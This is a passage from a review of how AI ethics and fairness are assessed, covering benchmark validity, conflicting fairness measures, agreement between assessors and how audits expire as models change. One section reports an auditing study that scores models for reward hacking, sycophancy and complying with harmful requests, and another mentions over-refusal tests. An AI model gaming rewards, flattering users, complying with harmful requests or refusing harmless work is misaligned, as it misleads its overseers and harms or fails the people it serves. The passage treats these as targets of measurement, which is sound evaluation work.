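In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) question the validity of the ETHICS dataset, mainly because they think its builders misunderstood the theories behind three of its five parts. The deontology cases test whether a model understands rules, but some utilitarians also follow rules, which they choose for their consequences. Correct answers therefore don't show which theory a model applies, if any. The virtue cases test whether a model can identify character traits, which matter in every major moral theory. The utilitarianism cases ask which situation is more pleasant, although many utilitarians care about more than pleasure.

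The two philosophers also relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of these parts. The most common problems were:

- in 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, they disagreed with the original label;
- 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context;
- 18% of the deontology prompts required only knowledge of what is physically impossible.

As an invented example of the last problem, a model with no concept of duty could still reject the excuse "I can't feed the cat because it lives on the sun". The percentages are rough. The sample was 100 pairs, so the 19% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the two people who relabelled the pairs were critics of the dataset. Their training also makes them better judges of what a moral theory implies than of which situation most people would find more pleasant. The conceptual objection is stronger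 because it does not depend on the sample. It weakens the claim that ETHICS tests moral theories more than the claim that it tests widely shared judgements.

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank the models in a similar order. The rankings from the two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, were more similar to those from tests of general capability than to each other.

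This result means that a higher ETHICS score may add little to what a buyer already knows from capability tests. ETHICS may still be a good test of the knowledge of ethics its builders set out to measure, because more capable models may know more about ethics.

In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" might hold a stereotype, but it might also just reason badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so better reasoning could be mistaken for greater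 fairness.

Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method can matter more than the topic. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge tended to agree with each other, even when they were meant to measure different things. They caution that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because the concepts they measure have several distinct parts, as well as because the tests are poor.

Some benchmarks did separate the properties they were built to separate. Refusal tests reward a model for declining dangerous requests, while over-refusal tests penalise it for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, as the over-refusal tests' designers had expected. Both properties are narrow and concern behaviour that a tester can observe.

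### Scoring the reasons

Some researchers want to score a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. A model that only imitates moral reasoning may answer familiar questions well and fail on new ones. The distinction matters most where the stakes are high, such as relying on a model to allocate organ transplants, an example the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives in its description of a *Nature* paper on the subject.

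*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin found that some ETHICS prompts lack context. Scoring the last skill addresses this problem, since a good answer may be to ask for more details.

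Scoring a model's reasoning requires someone to decide what good reasoning looks like, and the scoring rule can distort the result. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the reasoning behind a model's decisions against a list of criteria for each scenario. It adjusts the scores for length so that long answers don't gain an unfair advantage. Kierans and colleagues object that this adjustment rewards short answers that meet the criteria but reveal little of the reasoning.

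### Fairness measures that conflict

People who agree to measure fairness still have to choose between measures that cannot all be satisfied. Suppose an employer uses the ranking tool on two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and knows who is qualified. In group A, 50% are qualified; in group B, 20% are. In both groups, the employer selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it selects are qualified.

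| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| All applicants selected | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 5% |

The groups fare equally by two measures. A qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group, and selection is equally good evidence in both that someone is qualified. By a third measure, they fare differently, since an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.40, far below the four-fifths threshold.

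The unequal error rates follow from the other numbers:

share of unqualified people selected = r × (1 − v)/v × q/(1 − q)

Suppose a tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. If q is the share of a group who are qualified, the tool selects a fraction 0.2 × q/(1 − q) of the group's unqualified people. This error rate depends only on q, so it can be equal across groups only if they contain the same share of qualified people. The same is true for any other pair of percentages that the groups share, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person.

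The employer could equalise this error rate by selecting 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40. Then only half of those selected from group B would be qualified, compared with 80% in group A, and recruiters might learn to distrust group B's results. To equalise the selection rates at 50%, the employer would have to select 500 people from group B, at least 300 of them unqualified. Both changes help some people at the expense of others, so neither is a technical correction.

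Who loses also depends on what people are selected for. In hiring, unqualified applicants in group A gain, since they get interviews that similar applicants in group B do not. If a court were instead selecting people to label high-risk, the same numbers would put group A at a disadvantage. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had this structure, with one side judging fairness by error rates and the other by calibration. Jacobs and Wallach describe this as a disagreement about values, and warn that presenting it as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects.

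The example also assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In practice, the employer might rely on managers' past ratings of similar staff. If managers had underrated people from group B, the figure of 20% would be too low, and the calculations based on it would also be wrong. COMPAS had a similar weakness, because its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest.

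### What researchers have tried to measure

Fairness is also the principle that researchers have measured most. The survey by Rismani and colleagues covers 791 measures from 257 papers, sorted by 11 principles of AI ethics. About 90% of the measures concern just four of them:

| Principle | Measures | Share of all measures | Part of the system that most of them examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output |
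| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | Interaction between users and output |
| The other seven principles together | 79 | about 10% | Interaction between users and output |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because some measures belong to more than one principle. The seven less-studied principles are freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. At least some of these can be measured. For autonomy, researchers have recorded how often people accept an AI system's suggestions and how far it shifts their decisions. The hospital in Brescia could have used such measures to investigate whether radiologists stayed too close to BS-Net's score. A high acceptance rate would not have proved there was a problem, though, since radiologists should accept a correct score.

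Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Those criteria were often vague, such as requiring a good explanation to be "stable" without specifying how much variation is acceptable. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few on environmental harm tracked energy use or emissions over time.

Rismani and colleagues also found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to harm that users experienced. A count of offensive words in a chatbot's output, for example, indicates a hazard but does not show whether anyone was hurt. Self-reports come closer to people's experience, and 137 of the measures (17.3%) relied on people's perceptions. But people can misjudge a system, and Rismani and colleagues often could not tell which hazard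 or harm these measures indicated.

These figures cover only peer-reviewed computing research. The database search covered papers published from January 2017 to August 2023, and the team stopped collecting studies in February 2024. The figures therefore exclude most research on the current generation of language models, as well as unpublished measures that companies use internally.

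## Do different assessors reach the same findings?

Suppose one expert panel reviews the ranking tool in March and another reviews it in September. Each lists ten problems, and five problems appear on both lists. This could happen even if the tool hadn't changed. If it had 20 problems all along and each panel had an even chance of noticing each one, the panels would typically list about ten each, with about five in common. The employer might wrongly conclude that it had fixed five problems and gained five new ones.

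When two assessments differ, the employer can conclude that the system has changed only if it knows how much assessors differ on an unchanged system. This is a question of reliability, and it applies to scores as well as to expert findings.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors can agree often without sharing any judgement. If each flags 5% of cases at random, both will leave most cases unflagged, and they will agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two assessors, removes this effect:

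κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each flagged the same number of cases as before but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Landis and Koch proposed a commonly used set of labels for these values in 1977. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* reproduces the labels, which call values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". The labels are conventions and do not show how much agreement a particular decision needs.

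### Ethics flags at a conference

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested the consistency of its own reviewers in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave the two copies of each paper to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews. Reviewers had to answer yes or no to the question "Should this paper be sent for ethics review?" One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

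| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

- observed agreement: (3 + 840)/882 = 0.9558
- chance agreement: (23/882 × 22/882) + (859/882 × 860/882) = 0.9503
- κ = (0.9558 − 0.9503)/(1 − 0.9503) = 0.11

The committees agreed on almost 96% of the papers, but nearly all of these were papers that neither had flagged. At least one committee flagged 42 papers, and both flagged only three of them. If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have overlapped on 0.6 papers on average, and on three or more only about 2% of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. Even so, whether the other 39 papers were flagged depended on which committee read them.

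Kappa can be misleading when flags are this rare. *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, a systematic review, notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when few items qualify. It is also unstable, since one more paper flagged by both committees would have raised the NeurIPS figure to 0.16. But a simpler measure also suggests low agreement, as each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers the other flagged.

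The same committees agreed better on whether to accept a paper. They disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.34, or 0.31 without the 118 papers that authors withdrew.

Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistent flags to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. The result is good evidence that a yes-or-no referral by people who are mainly judging scientific quality is an unreliable first filter. It is much weaker evidence about full reviews of deployed systems. The experiment did not compare the findings of the specialist ethics reviewers who received the flagged papers. The reviewers also did not question a system's owners or watch people use it, as an expert panel might. This extra information could help two panels agree, but it would also give them more to disagree about.

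### Ethics committees with the same protocol

Medicine offers evidence about fuller reviews, because committees must approve research on people and researchers can send the same application to several of them. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues compared the decisions of three English committees that each reviewed the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. Only one committee's decision counted for each application, and the other two committees received dummy copies that were not marked as such. All three reached the same decision on 11 applications and differed on 7, including one that received three different decisions. Kappa was 0.286 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.73), so the study is too small to tell whether agreement was poor or good.

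Committees that reach the same decision may still have different reasons. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes of English committees that had reviewed identical studies. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information, and six gave an unfavourable one. Together they raised 130 themes, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. On average, those eight made up just 23% of the themes a committee raised.

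In a second exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. Together they raised 87 themes, and at least half the committees raised 14 of them. These counts probably exaggerate the ethical disagreement, since many themes were administrative, such as the wording of an information sheet. In both exercises, the committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers, who might have resolved some of their concerns.

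A third study avoided some of these problems. Researchers planning a trial with premature babies presented it to 12 committees that did not know about the comparison, and most could question the researchers. Nine committees approved the trial and three refused. All 12 discussed the plan to enrol babies unless their parents opted out, and the three that refused considered this form of consent ethically invalid. These committees noticed the same issue but judged it differently, whereas those reviewing the herbal medicine trial often noticed different issues.

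### Expert reviews of AI systems

There is little direct evidence on whether different assessors of an AI system reach the same findings. The ideal study would give one deployed system to two independent expert panels and compare their findings. The published reviews of the systems in Brescia, Friesland and Seoul each describe an assessment by a single team, so they cannot show whether a second team would have agreed.

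In a classroom exercise described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 students into teams and gave each team one of two imagined products, a general-purpose video chatbot or a version that conducted first job interviews. Each team filled in one of three existing assessment forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a US federal council. Afterwards, five students listed stereotyping among their main concerns, all of whom had used the Microsoft form. Several students who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, worried about children.

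This suggests that the form influences which harms assessors name. Johnson and Heidari did not measure how closely two teams using the same form would agree. They compared the students' concerns and reported no agreement statistic for the completed assessments. The participants were also students, and they assessed a fictional product from a one-paragraph description.

Groups within a single assessment can also classify and describe similar issues differently, as the developers of Z-Inspection report. In the Brescia assessment, which Vetter and colleagues say involved over 40 experts, the groups produced more than 50 issues, too many for one person to keep in mind. The team first tried sorting the issues by the European requirements that the groups had assigned to them, but similar issues appeared under "vastly different" ones. The groups also used different technical vocabularies, which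 made overlaps hard to recognise. The team eventually built software that grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and people then agreed on the final list.

Counts of issues can mislead because the requirement an assessor chooses for an issue depends on their background. Suppose engineers file the ranking tool's treatment of carers under technical robustness, while ethicists file it under fairness. Both may have understood the problem correctly, but an employer comparing the number of fairness issues across reviews would see it change with the team. Counts can still mislead after the software has run, because the length of the final list depends on how readily the team merges similar issues.

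### Disagreement behind the numbers

Benchmark scores also depend on someone's judgement. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 chatbot replies for harmful content. One flags 30 replies and the other flags 50, with 20 in common. They agree on 96% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.48. If the second rater replaced the first, the measured rate of harmful replies would rise from 3% to 5% even though the chatbot had not changed.

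Benchmark builders can hide such disagreement by removing the cases that cause it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for much of ETHICS. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, found that leaving out disputed questions raised the reported accuracy even though no labels changed. The study also notes that the legal provisions it examined do not prescribe a common statistic for agreement between repeated runs, so two organisations can test consistency in different ways.

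AI judges are cheaper than human raters, but they disagree too. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which one language model acts as auditor and invents a situation to provoke a particular behaviour in the model under test. Other models then judge the transcript on a scale from 1 to 10. The three judges were GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

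α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It can also handle more than two assessors, missing scores and ordered scales, where a gap between 2 and 9 should count as more disagreement than a gap between 2 and 3. Alpha was 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts very similarly, while MiniMax M2.5 differed more from both, so the choice of panel members matters for AI judges too.

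When the same judges rated how realistic each situation was, alpha ranged from −0.04 to 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute this mainly to the narrow range of the scores, most of which were high. If judges give nearly every situation an 8 or a 9, shuffling their scores barely increases their disagreement, so alpha falls towards zero. The judges may well have agreed that the situations were fairly realistic, but with alpha this low, their scores are of little use for ranking the situations by realism.

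The choice of auditor made a larger difference. The table gives the average scores when the auditor had no extra material, with 20 runs for each combination. A higher score means more of the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model under test | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
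| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Grok 4.5 scored almost three times as high for reward hacking with one auditor as with the other, a difference too large to explain by chance. Someone who changed auditors between two assessments could easily mistake this for a change in the model. Reward hacking scores also rose when the researchers gave the auditors a summary of a related benchmark.

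Comparisons between models can be more robust than the scores. Both auditors rated DeepSeek V4 Flash clearly more sycophantic than Grok 4.5, but their estimates of the gap differed. Slater and colleagues did not use human judges, so the study does not show whether people would have agreed with the AI panel or with each other.

### Treating disagreement as information

Some defenders of expert review do not regard all disagreement as error. Vetter and colleagues consider it a strength of their method that people from different fields see different sides of a problem. For example, the experts' dispute over the skin lesion tool was useful to its owners. Angell and colleagues argue that some inconsistency comes from differences in moral judgement, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, and some from carelessness and conflicts of interest, which a committee should reduce.

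The NeurIPS experiment found a similar mixture. The organisers asked the senior reviewers of papers with conflicting decisions to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had missed a serious fault that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof, and a disagreement of that kind is an error that should be corrected rather than preserved as a difference of perspective.

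Recording disagreement also works only if the panel raises both views. A panel that never thinks of carers will not record a dispute about them, and its report may look unanimous. Readers therefore need to know who was on the panel. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe its auditors, assumptions and limitations. Of the 20 reports on leading AI systems it examined, 12 gave some information about the auditors' expertise, but only 3 described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

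Differences between assessors also give an AI company that can choose its assessor a reason to pick a lenient one. In the study by Angell and colleagues, one committee gave unfavourable opinions on five of the 18 applications, while the other two each did so on two. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for a body that audits the auditors.

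### Shared rubrics

A rubric describes what each score means so that assessors apply the same standard. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test in which two assessors used a rubric to score the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3, working from the same fixed set of records. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how the weights treat larger gaps.

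This is much better than chance, but if a control's score moves from 1 to 2 between two reviews by different assessors, the change could be due to the assessors alone. Most disagreements arose where the assessors had only a written description and no separate item to inspect. For the ranking tool, this is a reason to ask for the interview log as well as the employer's fairness policy.

Agreement can be higher when the question is mainly factual. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how thoroughly published reports covered seven kinds of social impact, which is easier than judging whether a system treats people fairly. In a sample of 390 items that two people had scored independently, the scores were identical for 85.4%, and alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other.

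Raters can also agree fairly well on more evaluative questions if the scales are fixed. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five raters scored proposed benefits, risks and mitigations on qualities such as plausibility and severity. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 to 0.85. However, Kendall's W compares only how raters rank the items. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, W can still be 1, even though they could disagree about which risks exceed a threshold.

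Rubrics are less effective at getting assessors to notice the same issues. The English ethics committees shared a template with ten areas to consider, but they still raised different issues and sometimes recorded them under the wrong heading. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* likewise cites several studies in which ethics boards interpreted or applied the same guidelines differently. A more detailed form might increase agreement without making the findings more complete, since the classroom exercise suggests that assessors who use the same form may also overlook the same harms.

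### Independent findings and calibration cases

In Z-Inspection, the working groups first report separately, which preserves their disagreements long enough for someone to measure them. But the groups have different expertise, so differences between radiologists and engineers are weak evidence of whether a second group of radiologists would agree with the first. To measure that, the organiser would need two groups with similar backgrounds.

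Comparing independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both groups missed. Suppose two groups each find ten problems, and five appear on both lists. The second group has then found half of the first group's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total. The groups found 15 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. In practice this estimate is likely to be too low, because both groups will tend to find the problems that are easier to notice.

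A calibration case is one that several assessors review so that their standards can be compared. The herbal medicine and sleep box studies served this purpose for the English committees. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee that differs greatly from the others may need training. They also warn against comparing scores from different exercises, since a contentious study can produce more disagreement. Their data show that such exercises can detect inconsistency, but not that training afterwards reduces it.

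Calibration can separate a change in the assessors from a change in the system. Suppose the March panel found 10 problems with the ranking tool. The September panel first reviews the March records and finds 14 problems, then assesses the current version and finds 9. Comparing the two panels' reports would suggest almost no improvement, from 10 to 9, but by the September panel's standard the number has fallen from 14 to 9. The same check works for a benchmark with a new AI judge, if the tester has kept the old answers and can have the new judge rescore them.

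### Separating facts from value judgements

To answer the NeurIPS question about sending a paper for ethics review, a reviewer had to notice a possible harm, decide how serious it was and decide whether it justified a referral. If one reviewer answered yes and another no, nobody can tell from their answers which of these judgements they disagreed on.

A panel can consider the factual and moral questions separately. Two teams with the same log should agree on how far down the list the ranking tool places applicants with a two-year gap, because that is a factual question. Panel members may still disagree about whether the ranking is unfair to carers, whatever view they take of moral truth, so the report can state how many took each side and why. If the September panel confirms the March panel's facts but judges them more harshly, the employer can see that its tool has not changed.

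The division is not always clear. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees disagreed about whether the researchers would be collecting human tissue that the law regulates, because they interpreted the word "storage" differently. Assessors of the ranking tool could similarly disagree about a term like "selected". One team might count everyone the tool placed in the top twenty, and another only those the recruiters interviewed. The two teams would then calculate different impact ratios from the same records without either making a mistake.

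## How long an assessment stays valid, and what repeating it costs

The employer needs to know how quickly an assessment's findings go out of date and how much it costs to renew them. Suppose two expert panels examine the ranking tool in March and agree on everything, and in April the provider replaces the language model inside the tool. The employer's report, however good, now describes software it no longer uses, and the employer can't tell this from reading it.

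### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months. The prompt told a language model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up seeking its first funding, and asked whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The main comparisons used the same pitch, for an AI tool that teaches languages, and varied only the founder.

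Each founder had one of 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and had attended one of six universities, which made 216 founders in all. Three of the universities counted as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three did not (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model assessed every founder 25 times, so testing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The whole study took 248,400 calls, mostly because the last round added five other pitches.

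The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Facchini could access only one of them in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its Mistral Large model from 2024, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under its original name, which includes a date, and Facchini sent it the same prompts as before.

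GPT-4.1 still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk. Facchini measures it with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual values:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In 2025, elite founders received an average of €16,950 more than other founders. Dividing this by the standard deviation of about €36,000 gives an effect size (d) of 0.47. In 2026 the difference was €12,966 and d was 0.37. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026. Founders with French names received more than those with White American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but not in 2026 (d = 0.00).

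Dividing by the standard deviation makes d comparable across models, but it can also mislead. Between Mistral's older and newer models, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the difference in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. An auditor who reported only one of these measures would reach a different conclusion about whether the elite advantage had grown or shrunk, depending on which one they chose.

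### How certain the change is

Facchini tracked nine effects in GPT-4.1: one for elite education, one for gender, five for origin and two for the country of the university. If none of the nine had changed, differences at least this large, taken together, would arise about one time in 200 (joint test, p = 0.005), which is good evidence that at least one of them had changed.

To limit false alarms across the nine comparisons, Facchini used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The strictest version of the test also treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the sample, because thousands of answers about the same six French names are weak evidence about French founders with other names.

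On this test, the correction raised the p-value for the French effect from 0.015 to about 0.13, and for elite education from 0.084 to 0.585. After the correction, no single effect was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The joint test could still be significant because it combines several moderate shifts.

The appropriate test depends on the claim. When Facchini counted each call separately, the changes in the elite effect and the French effect both remained significant after correction. This supports the claim that GPT-4.1 treated these 216 invented founders differently a year later, but not that French founders in general lost an advantage.

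Results also vary from one run to the next. Five weeks after the second round, GPT-4.1's elite advantage was almost unchanged at 0.38, which suggests that its fall over the year was more than ordinary variation. But over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although neither the model's name nor Facchini's settings had changed. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, which is too few times to tell whether such swings are normal. If they are, the effect size reported in an audit can be wrong even a month later.

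Facchini formed the study's theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are consistent with the theory but do not independently test it. The 2025 responses do not record which model produced them, and only the saved code shows that it was GPT-4.1. Elite education is not a protected trait like sex or ethnicity. An investor might have sound reasons to value it, and Facchini does not claim that the advantage is unfair. The study uses it because the effect is large and appears in every model. Biases that the law prohibits could last for a longer or shorter time.

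### Changed service and replaced models

Facchini distinguishes two ways audit evidence expires. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for example with new safety filters, default settings or hardware. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output. In product drift, the provider removes or replaces the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began to route requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software using the old name kept working but received answers from a different model.

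Changing how a model is served can look the same from the outside as replacing it. Facchini can tell that GPT-4.1's answers changed, but not whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or silently replaced it. The consequence for an employer with an old audit is the same either way.

Replacement can also move a bias to a place where the auditor isn't looking. DeepSeek's original model and its successor both favoured elite founders, but in different ways:

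| | DeepSeek-V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all founders who got funding | 59% | 74% |
| Elite founders' lead in the share funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Elite founders' lead in the amount, among those funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Elite founders' lead in the amount, counting rejections as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

The original model funded roughly 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, while its successor funded roughly 91% and 57%. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts that funded founders received would have reported that the gap between the two groups had fallen by about two-thirds. When rejected founders were included, the gap had more than doubled. The two measurements were a year apart, so Facchini cannot separate the effect of the new model from other changes during that year.

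The elite advantage was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. When Facchini tested six models on six pitches, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. A 2025 report that language models tend to favour elite founders would still have been right in 2026, but any figure it gave for the size of the effect would no longer have been accurate.

Facchini concludes that auditors should test a whole class of models, because a shared bias outlasts any single model. This would help a regulator decide which biases to look for, but it would help less with a numerical limit. With a limit of d = 0.40, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026, although no one had tried to make it fairer. DeepSeek's model would have passed and its successor would have failed.

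Deployers cannot count on advance notice that a model will be retired. Facchini examined the documents of five model providers and Together AI, and found that their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice in their documentation but gave three for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether those reasons applied. Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model, and no one has tested whether a second reader would classify them the same way.

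### Changes outside the system

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model avoids these problems, but its assessments can still expire. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 developers, auditors and researchers about systems that change after assessment. They sort the causes into three types: accidental ones, such as a shift in the incoming data; deliberate updates; and continual learning by design.

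Accidental changes are the hardest to cover in a certificate, because the software may stay the same. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. A rule that required a new assessment only after a software change would not have covered this drop.

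Brecker and colleagues therefore reject fixed validity periods. They give the example of certification under the EU's data protection law, which lasts three years, with yearly checks, if the system does not change substantially. They recommend basing each system's period on how quickly its data and surroundings change. The ranking tool could need a shorter period when the employer is hiring for new kinds of jobs.

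Even a careful first assessment can miss people whom the system has not yet encountered. One interviewee described a health application that counted steps to detect certain illnesses and did well in testing. In use, it failed on someone with a rare illness that affected how they walked. The developers at first suspected the device that recorded the steps. The assessment had been wrong about such patients from the start, rather than becoming outdated, but only continued checking could reveal the mistake.

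According to the interviewees, assessors often have to re-examine the entire system after each round of learning because they cannot tell which parts the new data has affected. Some organisations respond by not retraining their systems, which keeps the paperwork valid but makes the systems less accurate over time. A rule that makes every change expensive can discourage good changes as well as bad ones. For example, a provider that knows how to treat carers more fairly might delay the update to avoid paying for another audit.

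The interviews took place from August to November 2022, before most organisations used large language models. They show which problems experts saw but don't measure how common each one is. Later evidence from Facchini supports the general point that a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

### Calendar dates and triggers

A calendar rule, such as New York City's requirement for a yearly audit of hiring software, is easy to enforce because anyone can check the date on the report. Its weakness is that the system can change between audits. If the system is equally likely to change on any day, people will rely on an outdated audit for six months on average with yearly audits, or about two weeks with monthly tests.

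*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes setting the interval between assessments according to how fast each kind of evidence has been found to decay. If evidence decays at a steady rate λ, the share still valid after t years is e^(−λt). Three of Facchini's four models disappeared from their access route within a year, which would make λ about 1.4 per year. At that rate, about 60% of the models should have disappeared within eight months, but all four were still available until then, and three disappeared between 14 May and 1 June 2026. Four models are far too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern shows why a smooth curve may be a poor guide when providers decide when to withdraw models. It suits gradual changes better, such as a shift in the kinds of people who apply for jobs.

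The alternative is to reassess when something changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes aviation as its model, where DO-330, a standard for software tools, defines which changes require a new check. The company seeking approval must prove that a change is harmless. If the same rule applied to the ranking tool, its provider would have to show that a new model did not affect how applicants fared. Without that rule, the employer would have to discover the change and prove that it mattered.

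Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that certificates for leading AI systems should lapse or drop to a lower grade when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would state the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and safety settings, and what kind of change requires a review. The proposal combines this with regular checks at different speeds:

- yearly or half-yearly assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture;
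- reviews after specific events, such as a new release or a serious incident;
- continuous automated checks of whatever changes fastest, such as a model's responses.

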